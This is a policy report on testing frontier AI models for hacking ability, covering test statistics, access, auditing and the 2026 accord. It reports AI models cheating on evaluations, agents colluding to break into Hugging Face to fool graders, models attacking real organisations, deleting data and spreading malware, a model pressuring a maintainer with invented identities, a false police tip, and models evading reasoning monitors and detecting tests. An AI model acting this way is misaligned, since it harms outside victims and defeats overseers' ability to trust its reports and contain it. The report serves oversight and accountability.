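AISI pays less than private employers, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical people into government. Part of the attraction may be the chance to test unreleased models from several companies, which employees of a single company don't get. If so, the White House's intervention in September threatened AISI's recruitment as well as its tests. AISI regained access after 17 days, but specialists considering a job there might reasonably wonder how long that access will last.

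Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI's technical staff its most critical asset and warn against stretching them too thin. They advise against having AISI fund other people's research or lead the introduction of AI in public services. They also want AISI to rely less on testing before release, partly because its access to models is uncertain and partly because other public bodies and American non-profits increasingly compete with it. That would be a loss for hacking tests, since AISI is the only body that regularly publishes detailed results on American companies' models without working for any of them.

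CAISI has had more trouble keeping people. ABC News reported that other staff had left as well as its directors. The centre is so small that a few departures can take away much of its practical knowledge of how to set up a difficult test. A larger budget would help, but it wouldn't by itself reassure job candidates who had seen that turnover.

The NSA, by contrast, has trouble hiring AI researchers. It can hire only US citizens who pass a security investigation, and many AI researchers working in the United States are foreign. Its staff also can't publish secret work, and researchers often need to publish to advance their careers. These rules are a bigger obstacle to hiring people who know how to get the best out of a new AI model than to hiring experts in breaking into networks, whom the NSA has long trained itself. A good hacking test needs both kinds of people.

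### Hard tests wear out quickly

Test facilities also quickly become too easy for the best models. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI expected Zero Energy, which took five months to build, to remain unsolved for some time, but the two Astra models solved it the first time AISI ran them on it. The range is still useful for measuring weaker models and for finding out when open-weight models catch up, but AISI already needs a harder one to tell the best models apart.

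Some of Irregular's short challenges, each of which tests one skill, have the same problem. Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, so neither set can measure further improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and 85%.

The third set tests evasion, the ability to avoid detection, and models can still improve on it. Astra averaged 52% and Sol 51%. AISI's ranges can't measure this skill properly because they are undefended. The results suggest that Astra improved a great deal at breaking in but hardly at all at avoiding detection. AISI's headline result, success on every attempt, can't show that difference. A government tester could assess models more fully by buying or borrowing such tests from a private firm.

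An evaluator with a suitable facility also needs models to test there. By 1 December, AISI had published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI models, though it said it expected to test other companies' models. The most demanding public test of hacking ability therefore couldn't yet show whether Anthropic or Google had a model as good as Astra.

### What a small number of runs can miss

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of taking over a simulated network in each run. A tester who stops after five runs has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of seeing only failures and concluding that the model can't do it. After fifty runs, the chance of seeing only failures falls to about 0.5%.

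If a model succeeds at a rate p, a tester who makes n runs will see no successes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Model's true success rate | Chance of missing it in 5 runs | In 10 runs | In 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 3% | Almost 0% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 61% |

AISI usually makes ten runs on a range. That is enough to detect a model that succeeds a third of the time, but ten failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A tester would need 29 runs to be 95% sure of seeing at least one success from a model that succeeds one time in ten.

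The runs themselves are surprisingly cheap. A full run on one range with an Opus model costs about $85, so fifty runs would cost about $4,250, which even CAISI could easily afford. Testing five models on ten ranges, with fifty runs for each combination, would cost about $212,500. Raising the token limit tenfold as well could bring the cost to $2.1 million, more than a fifth of CAISI's yearly budget.

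Time may be a tighter limit than money. Fifty consecutive runs, each as long as the fastest success on Zero Energy, would take 11 days. A tester can run several at once, but each needs its own copy of the network, and someone has to check that the model hasn't cheated or got stuck because of a fault in the setup. With 30 days or less, a small team might have to choose between more runs and better elicitation.

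An attacker can keep trying for longer than a tester. A model that succeeds only 1% of the time needs 100 runs on average to get one success. At the same price, those runs would cost about $8,500, which is little for a criminal gang if the target is valuable. A tester who made 50 runs would miss this ability 61% of the time. On a real network, unlike a range, an attack that fails noisily may alert the defenders, but a gang can spread its attempts over a hundred badly defended companies.

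The calculation holds only if each run is an independent try by the same model. If every run fails because the tester's software is missing a tool, fifty runs are no better than five. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview on "Cooling Tower" suggest that more runs also can't make up for having the wrong version of a model. If the first version had matched the newer one's 30% success rate, it would have had only about a 3% chance of failing ten times in a row, so AISI probably needed the newer version rather than more runs of the old one.

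### Testing before employees start using a model

Most outside testing is meant to finish before a model's public release, but employees may start using the model weeks or months earlier to write code and do research, sometimes with fewer safeguards than customers will get. A thief could copy the model during that time, and an AI agent with access to the company's systems could do damage there. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits should cover internal use because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

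OpenAI already does some testing this early. Its safety overview for Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block internal use if the model doesn't behave as its developers intend. Testing at that point is sensible, but good behaviour is different from hacking ability. A well-behaved model with strong hacking skills could still be very dangerous if stolen.

Early hacking tests of Astra were enough to justify stricter security for internal work. OpenAI based its August warning on these preliminary results while it continued to test the model.

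An outside tester could copy this approach by running a short set of tests before a company lets its staff use a new model widely, then a full evaluation closer to release. Both rounds are necessary because further training can add abilities that the early version lacked. The White House's August framework encourages only the later round, which offers no protection in the months before it.

The government also has to know there is something to test. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. Private talks about this began in the summer. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate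 threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

The voluntary system worked in this case, at least in that the companies warned the government months before they told the public. But officials learned of the progress because the companies chose to tell them. A tester who sees only the models a company submits can't tell whether the company has a stronger one, or whether its researchers have found a more dangerous use for a model that already passed.

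### Are the companies' reasons for limiting access good ones?

The best reason not to give an agency its own copy of a closed model is the risk of theft. Anyone who stole the model's parameters could do what users of open-weight models do, including removing the refusals, and the company could never get the parameters back. VandeHei reported that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work on encryption, and noted that the companies are responsible for their own security. If the company keeps its copy, a second one at the NSA gives thieves another target, though an NSA facility might well be harder to break into than the company's servers.

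This is a much weaker reason to refuse a version with reduced safeguards, because the tester can use the model through the company's servers without receiving the parameters. The main danger is that someone takes over the tester's account and uses the model for hacking. The company can reduce that risk by accepting connections only from particular machines, setting an end date for access and watching for unusual amounts of use.

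For tests that need deeper access, staff from AISI or an auditing firm could retrain a model or inspect its parameters on the company's premises, using computers that prevent copying. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to only part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. They point out that companies already share secrets under controlled conditions with financial auditors, potential buyers and specialists who attack their systems to find flaws.

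Working on the company's computers could expose the tester's secret tasks, though. A contract or a rule against logging may be enough for most testers, but neither is likely to satisfy the NSA if a task reveals how the agency breaks into foreign networks. The NSA therefore has a better case than other testers for getting its own copy of a model, at least for the few tests that depend on such secrets.

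Companies also want to protect trade secrets. A model's full reasoning could help a competitor train an imitation, and training records could reveal methods that took years to develop. Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system read material too sensitive to share directly and give auditors a summary or analysis. This might work for a narrow question, such as whether a particular test appeared in the training data. But the auditor would have to trust that the company gave the AI system all the records and that the system missed nothing. For visible reasoning, a confidentiality agreement with a government tester should usually be enough, because the tester doesn't compete with the developer.

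The last objection is delay, since a few weeks can matter a great deal to a company whose rival is about to launch. But an outside test doesn't have to add its full length to the schedule, because it can run while the company works on safeguards. OpenAI took four weeks to get from its first internal warning about Astra to the release. A government team that started on the day of the warning could have used nearly all of a 30-day window while OpenAI was strengthening the safeguards.

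That works only if the government team is ready to start. Two of the five developers with CAISI agreements could easily submit models in the same month. With $10 million a year, CAISI may have to make one of them wait or test both less thoroughly. Companies that worry about delay therefore have a commercial reason to support a larger budget for CAISI, as OpenAI has done.

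## What goes wrong in the tests themselves, and who answers for it?

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each ran hacking tests in which a model attacked real people or organisations. In most cases the model was trying to get around an obstacle in its task. Such workarounds can also make a test score wrong, even when they harm nobody outside the laboratory.

### Models that break the rules of a test

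A model taking a hacking test is allowed to attack the target, but not to attack the grading system or search the internet for the answer. AISI calls it cheating when a model goes outside these limits to reach its goal by a shortcut, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which AISI published on 21 July 2026, reports that all five models studied tried to cheat during capture-the-flag tasks, although nobody had prompted them to. AISI staff used an AI monitor to read records of what the models thought and did. They checked the monitor against examples of cheating they had found by hand, but it can still miss cases, so AISI treats the results as lower bounds. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates.

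| Model | Test runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from 67 of 475 runs. If the other models had about as many runs, the differences between the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, though the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't. More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI thinks how a developer trains a model matters more than how capable the model is.

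These rates are high enough to distort comparisons between models. If a model cheated undetected in 14% of its runs, and would otherwise have failed those runs, its score would be 14 points too high. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were only 2.8 points apart on AISI's expert tasks. AISI staff therefore read transcripts by hand before publishing a score, and to the best of their knowledge no cheating has inflated a published result. According to AISI, cheating did significantly affect METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

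That reading is hard to replace. When AISI asked the models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much better evidence. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases. AISI couldn't check this for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it did not have full access to their reasoning.

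A test run can still be informative when the model breaks the rules. A model that breaks into the grading system, for example, has shown that it can hack, though not in the way the test was meant to measure. Evaluators should therefore throw out the score but keep the transcript.

### Models that can tell they are being tested

A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would elsewhere, or deliberately perform badly. In April 2026, AISI put an AI agent in an isolated environment and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research, according to a summary on AISI's *Blog*.

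OpenAI found in November that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes these findings from the system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*.

A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested matters less for a hacking score than for a test of behaviour. A capture-the-flag prompt usually tells the model that it is doing an exercise, and this would make the score misleading only if the model deliberately underperformed. But if a model refuses harmful requests or respects limits during a test, evaluators need to know whether it would do the same when it did not recognise that it was being tested.

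Models also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. In a September assessment of its own accidents, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation despite strong evidence against it. When researchers re-ran parts of the episode with clearer evidence, the model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

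Anthropic also built a simulated version of the episode to test newer models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% figure can't show how often they would attack a real target.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

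The most serious accident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards. The AI agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents contacted one another and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

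The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Early in the investigation, The Record reported that Hugging Face had found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets. Hugging Face's staff had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked them, so they switched to an open-weight model.

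OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty let the test continue. Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July, three days before an alert at OpenAI led to a full investigation. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July.

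OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role the next day and reported that the models had been trying to get the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. Many had found a way to produce correct answers but expected the grader to reject those answers because the agents had cheated. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check for cheating, so the agents gained nothing by attacking another company.

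The choice of tasks contributed to the incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Evaluators need hard tasks, but an agent with an impossible task and a large computing budget has time to try approaches other than solving it.

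### Anthropic's accidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day and had found three incidents by the next day. Each happened in a test environment from Irregular. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

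In one case, a fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Opus 4.7 attacked the real one. Anthropic reported in July that the model had accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data, and added in September that the model had deleted records. In another case, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, and it used what it learned from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic had managed to reach two organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything.

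The first search missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that Irregular had a similar accident while testing OpenAI's models. There too, a model attacked a real website that had the same name as a fictional target. One contractor's mistake had therefore affected tests for two competing developers. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes most of the problems to its controls on internet access.

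On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions, this time from evaluations and everyday internal use. In most of them, Claude could not finish a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes the worst known example. On 18 July the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out practice tasks on random web pages when it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip went into the website's spam and never reached a detective. Anthropic told police about it on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent it.

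Haiku 4.5 filled in a form, which took no hacking skill, and it wasn't taking a hacking test at the time. Strict security for only the most capable models would not have prevented this.

### AISI's accident

The accident that AISI disclosed in August happened between 25 and 28 July, while staff were comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them 122 times in total. Staff had deliberately left internet access on so that the models could download tools, as a real attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

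In the worst incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its volunteer maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on someone being alert.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on the morning of 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. The alarm came from general network monitoring, because nobody had set up a system to watch the test as it ran. Some prompts were also misconfigured and made the task look impossible to complete without breaking the rules. The misconfigured prompts don't fully explain what happened, since the agent also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions.

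Like OpenAI, AISI had missed a warning. In its study of cheating, AISI described an earlier test that a configuration mistake had also made impossible. During that test, a model used an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own systems. AISI published the study on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, and four days later it started a test with open internet access.

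AISI then paused its riskiest tests and restarted them on 1 October, when it published an update on its security changes. GPT-6 Astra came out during the pause, which may be one reason OpenAI's system card for it described no hacking test by AISI. AISI studied the problem in the meantime and reported on 28 September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

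### Who investigated, and who checked them

The accidents took very different amounts of time to come to light.

| Accident | When it happened | Tester understood it | Affected people told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 10–13 July | 20 July | By 21 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 27 July, except one organisation | 30 July |
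| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | By September | September |
| Anthropic, false police tip | 18 July | Unclear | 7 October | 9 October |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | By 4 August | 4 August |

Once OpenAI and Anthropic understood what had happened, they usually warned the victims within days. The long delays came earlier, when nobody was checking for problems. AISI took the least time to get from accident to public disclosure, though it had less to investigate. It was slower to warn the developers. On 3 August, six days after AISI detected the problem, OpenAI learned that one of its models was involved.

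All three began by investigating themselves, and Anthropic's experience shows the weakness of that. In July it called its accidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, largely because the models had said they thought they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement and found that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning had been biased towards continuing. The first account made Anthropic's product look better. To its credit, Anthropic published the correction itself.

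AISI doesn't sell a model, so it has less reason than a developer to play down what the model did, and it openly listed its own mistakes. But alarming behaviour also supports the case for having an AISI, which described the episode in its report as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". A reader might reasonably object that AISI should have uncovered it without involving an unsuspecting volunteer.

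OpenAI allowed the most extensive outside check whose results had been published by the end of August. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety group, spent a total of six days at the company and took no payment from it. They received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their account except the basic terms of the work. The investigators reported that, apart from the removals they disclosed, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

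Their remit was also narrow, leaving out the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's planned repairs. METR thinks a full investigation should examine whether the planned repairs would fix the underlying causes, The Decoder reported, but nobody outside OpenAI was assigned to do that in this case.

Anthropic gave METR broader terms, with an initial eight weeks of access and permission for employees to share confidential information. In August AISI said that it also intended to have METR review its incident, but they had not yet agreed on the scope. On 23 October AISI published a further inquiry of its own into why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. If METR completes all three reviews, it will have checked two of the largest developers and a government body, despite being a small organisation.

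### The October guidance

In October 2026, CISA, the NSA and CAISI (by then officially called CAISSI) issued voluntary joint advice on securing the environments where companies test AI models. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on the subject.

The agencies want technical barriers around each test, and separate tools to check that a model doesn't gain unauthorized access. Staff should search for hidden communication between agents. Companies should have a policy on when to shut down a test, and executives should hear about the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart work. The agencies also recommend independent outside auditors.

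Much of this advice applies to the summer's failures. A shutdown policy might have led OpenAI to stop its test on 27 June, and properly checking the barriers would probably have caught Irregular's configuration mistake.

The agencies also warn against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. Anthropic's findings support this warning. New monitors it tried, which read a model's reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. But METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that companies depend almost entirely on AI monitors because there is too much data for people to read. Although nobody could read 481 million transcripts, people can decide in advance which actions should automatically stop a test.

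Stricter isolation can also make a test less accurate. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet and a model without it may look weaker than it is. AISI's approach is to allow only the connections a test needs and to make staff justify any internet access. That seems better than a complete ban, although someone still has to choose the right connections.

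The advice is for companies, but two of the agencies that wrote it also test models. They could set an example by publishing the rules for their own unclassified tests.

### Who pays when a government's test does harm?

OpenAI faces a lawsuit from California and subpoenas from federal and state authorities, including Alabama's attorney general. A person harmed by a government's test would find it harder to hold the government liable, and no court appears to have ruled on such a case.

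In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government over its employees' negligence. But the act excludes harm caused by contractors, claims that arise abroad and decisions that involve policy judgement. Officials could argue that leaving a test connected to the internet to make it realistic was such a decision. The policy-judgement exception doesn't cover employees who break a specific, binding rule, so making the October guidance binding on the agencies' own tests would strengthen a victim's case.

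British law is somewhat more favourable to victims. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 makes the government liable for its employees' negligence in much the same way as a private employer. A claimant would still have to show that AISI owed them a duty of care, and courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses. The volunteer who rejected the malicious code probably lost too little to sue over, but a company that had accepted it might have had a viable claim. Since July 2026, any tester would struggle to argue that such an accident was unforeseeable.

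Responsibility would also be hard to divide. AISI chose the task, left internet access on and switched off the filters, but Anthropic trained the model that invented the false identities. After its own accidents, Anthropic approached the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a promise to fix things without accepting legal liability. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees with outside testers on internet access, monitoring and accident reporting, but its list did not mention who compensates the victims. Developers and governments could settle that in their testing agreements before an accident, because afterwards each would have a reason to blame the other.

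A more basic problem with classified testing is that victims may not know whom to sue. Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own but learned who was behind it only when OpenAI came forward. If a model escaped from a secret NSA test and damaged a hospital's network, the hospital might never find out where the attack came from.

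## Can independent auditors do what companies and governments cannot?

A private auditor doesn't sell the model it examines, as OpenAI does, or want to use it against foreign networks, as the NSA might. It could also check whether a company's own tests and safeguards work as the company describes, which government testers rarely see. But the auditor needs the company's permission, and the company usually also chooses and pays the auditor.

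### Who the private evaluators are and who pays them

Some evaluators are businesses that developers hire, and the main example for hacking is Irregular. OpenAI includes Irregular's results in its system cards, and Anthropic has run its own hacking tests in Irregular's environments. Other evaluators are non-profits, such as METR and Transluce, which makes tools for studying how AI agents behave. METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack, so it needs money from donors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic money too unpredictable and too scarce to support the number of evaluators the industry needs.

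Donors can have conflicts of interest too. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traced the money behind the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' own association. He found billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support evaluators, and staff who move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel about an environmental inspector with similar ties to BP and Shell. He doesn't identify a finding that a donor changed, but his main question is whether the public can trust these groups. METR applies a similar test in its own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less.

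Developers largely decide when to call in an evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents the developers, says outside assessments can confirm a company's claims, add independent methods and supply missing expertise "where appropriate". Charnock and colleagues quote similar wording from company policies, in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside tests "as appropriate" and OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible".

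Auditors' right to publish varies by contract. SecureBio, which tests models for biological dangers, has published reports on unreleased models, including GPT-5.5, separately from the developers. Irregular published its own assessment of GPT-6 Astra. But in the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could remove almost anything that wasn't already public.

### The evaluators' own standard

Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September, goes further for evaluators who work inside a company. It says the company should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make the evaluator's pay depend on its findings. It also says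 evaluators should get the same access as the company's senior risk staff, a direct line to the board, and protection against lawsuits and loss of funding if their findings are unwelcome.

The letter would also let a company remove sensitive details from a report, but only temporarily and for a few reasons, such as security or customers' privacy. This would help with hacking tests. For example, the company could withhold the name of the browser Astra broke into until someone fixed the flaws, and the evaluator could then publish it.

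The rule against other business would exclude Irregular, which supplies test environments to the developers whose models it assesses. Irregular is one of the few private firms with a long record of testing frontier models for hacking ability.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found gaps in AEF-1. Its checklist covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor, so it misses someone who left last month or has a job offer. When METR assessed Anthropic before the company's share offering, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the correct answer on the checklist was still "No". The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the checklist required, but a reader who saw only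 the checklist would have missed the conflict.

AEF-1 also bars the developer under test, but not its competitors, from controlling the assessor. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, as an embedded assessor. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still owns a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that nothing public shows Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

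### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much an audit can prove. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length and cost | What an audit could establish about hacking | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Whether standard tests bring out dangerous abilities in one system | Abilities that need better elicitation; other models; any deliberate concealment |
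| 2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Whether the company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Whether the company has trained a large model it hasn't disclosed | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Whether the company is hiding even small training runs or versions without safeguards | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

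At the first level, an auditor tests several versions of a model through the company's servers, with and without the safety filters. Such an audit might conclude, in an example from Brundage and colleagues, that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Irregular and AISI already produce results like this.

At the second level, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, reads logs and decision records, interviews staff, and checks whether the model is deliberately underperforming. It also verifies that the model it examined is the one the company is running. An audit like this could have settled whether the targets that Astra broke into were "hardened" by OpenAI's definition. The auditor could have examined the configurations that OpenAI kept secret and told the public what it found, without naming the product.

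The third level would deal with models that a government tester never hears about. The auditor would account for the company's computing power, as a financial auditor accounts for cash, and look for large training runs the company had not reported. The fourth would work even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor. It would include unannounced inspections, special hardware checks and rewards for whistleblowers, and might one day support an agreement between the United States and China.

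In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues expected the second level to be ready by mid-2026. They thought the third might be possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. Most known audits in 2026 were much smaller than a second-level audit. METR came closest in length, with an initial eight weeks of access to Anthropic's accident records, but it examined accidents rather than the company's hacking tests as a whole.

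The paper gives several reasons why an audit of a single model can mislead even when it is correct. The company may have a stronger model that the auditor didn't examine. It may also change a filter or setting after the test, as OpenAI did in 2026 with GPT-5.5's safeguards. Parts that are safe on their own can be unsafe together, as happened that July when OpenAI's supposedly separate agents made contact with each other. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, and findings to expire automatically when the facts behind them change.

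### Assessors who work inside the company

Charnock and colleagues proposed in September 2026 that evaluators work in the developer's offices, with much the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee. METR had tried this at Anthropic in March, when one of its employees spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. But one person could cover only part of the company's monitoring, and from April onwards Anthropic's models attacked real organisations during hacking tests.

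METR's second attempt was the Hugging Face investigation with Redwood Research. The investigators could not run the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There were so many records that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The proposal concentrates on three questions: whether the company would notice if one of its AI agents did something harmful, whether an agent can get around the restrictions on it, and whether the models deceive people or cheat, during training as well as after it. The answers would not provide a score for hacking ability, but an outsider could use them together to judge how likely the company is to have another accident like those of the summer. Charnock and colleagues also suggest assessing how well the company protects its model parameters, which would show how easily a thief could steal a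 model that is good at hacking.

Under the proposal, assessors would be present continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information, but the assessor would say whether the omissions affected the conclusions. A senior employee would have to respond to the findings, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board. Reporting to a government would come later, as the system matures.

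An assessor at OpenAI last summer might have asked why staff let the test continue after the alarm on 27 June. Under this proposal, however, the assessor could have complained only to OpenAI's management and board, and nobody outside the company could have stopped the test.

Charnock and colleagues point to on-site inspection in nuclear power, banking and meat production as precedents. These support putting inspectors on site, but offer weaker support for letting companies invite them. Inspectors at American nuclear plants and national banks work for a government regulator and have a legal right to be there, but an AI company could decline to renew an assessor's contract.

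Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella expressed general support. But Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that access doesn't guarantee a useful result. A skilled assessor with time to follow up an odd finding could learn more from a few systems than an overworked one could from the whole company.

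### The accord of 29 September 2026

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on 29 September. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), each company promised to set up "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether those controls work, and create a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

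Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. The text allows the promises to be turned into law later. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that so much trust should be placed in self-policing, and other critics found the wording vague.

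On 4 October Trump named the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to lead the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that oversees the accord (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The chairman's role could matter if a company publicly promised to hire an auditor and then didn't, because the FTC might treat that as deception, although nobody has tested the argument.

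The task force had adopted a charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December officials met the six companies and agreed on the first deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have a board committee review whether it is keeping to the accord.

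Under these dates, a company can hire an auditor a month before it has any standards for the auditor to apply, which leaves the auditor with little to work from at first. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that audits have no deadline. None of the December commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

It is also unclear whether the auditors will test hacking ability. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement describing controls that stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". That covers accidents like the Hugging Face attack. A criminal deliberately using a model to attack a hospital is a different problem, because a company could have excellent controls on its own agents and still sell a model that makes such attacks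 easier.

### Illinois makes an audit compulsory

Illinois's SB 315 requires a yearly audit that covers the law's section on published safety frameworks, including what the frameworks say about outside checks on catastrophic risks and safeguards.

An auditor has little to check when a company's framework is vague, and the low scores Stelling and colleagues gave companies' frameworks suggest this will be common. Yearly audits are also slow compared with the pace of model releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within about eight months in 2026.

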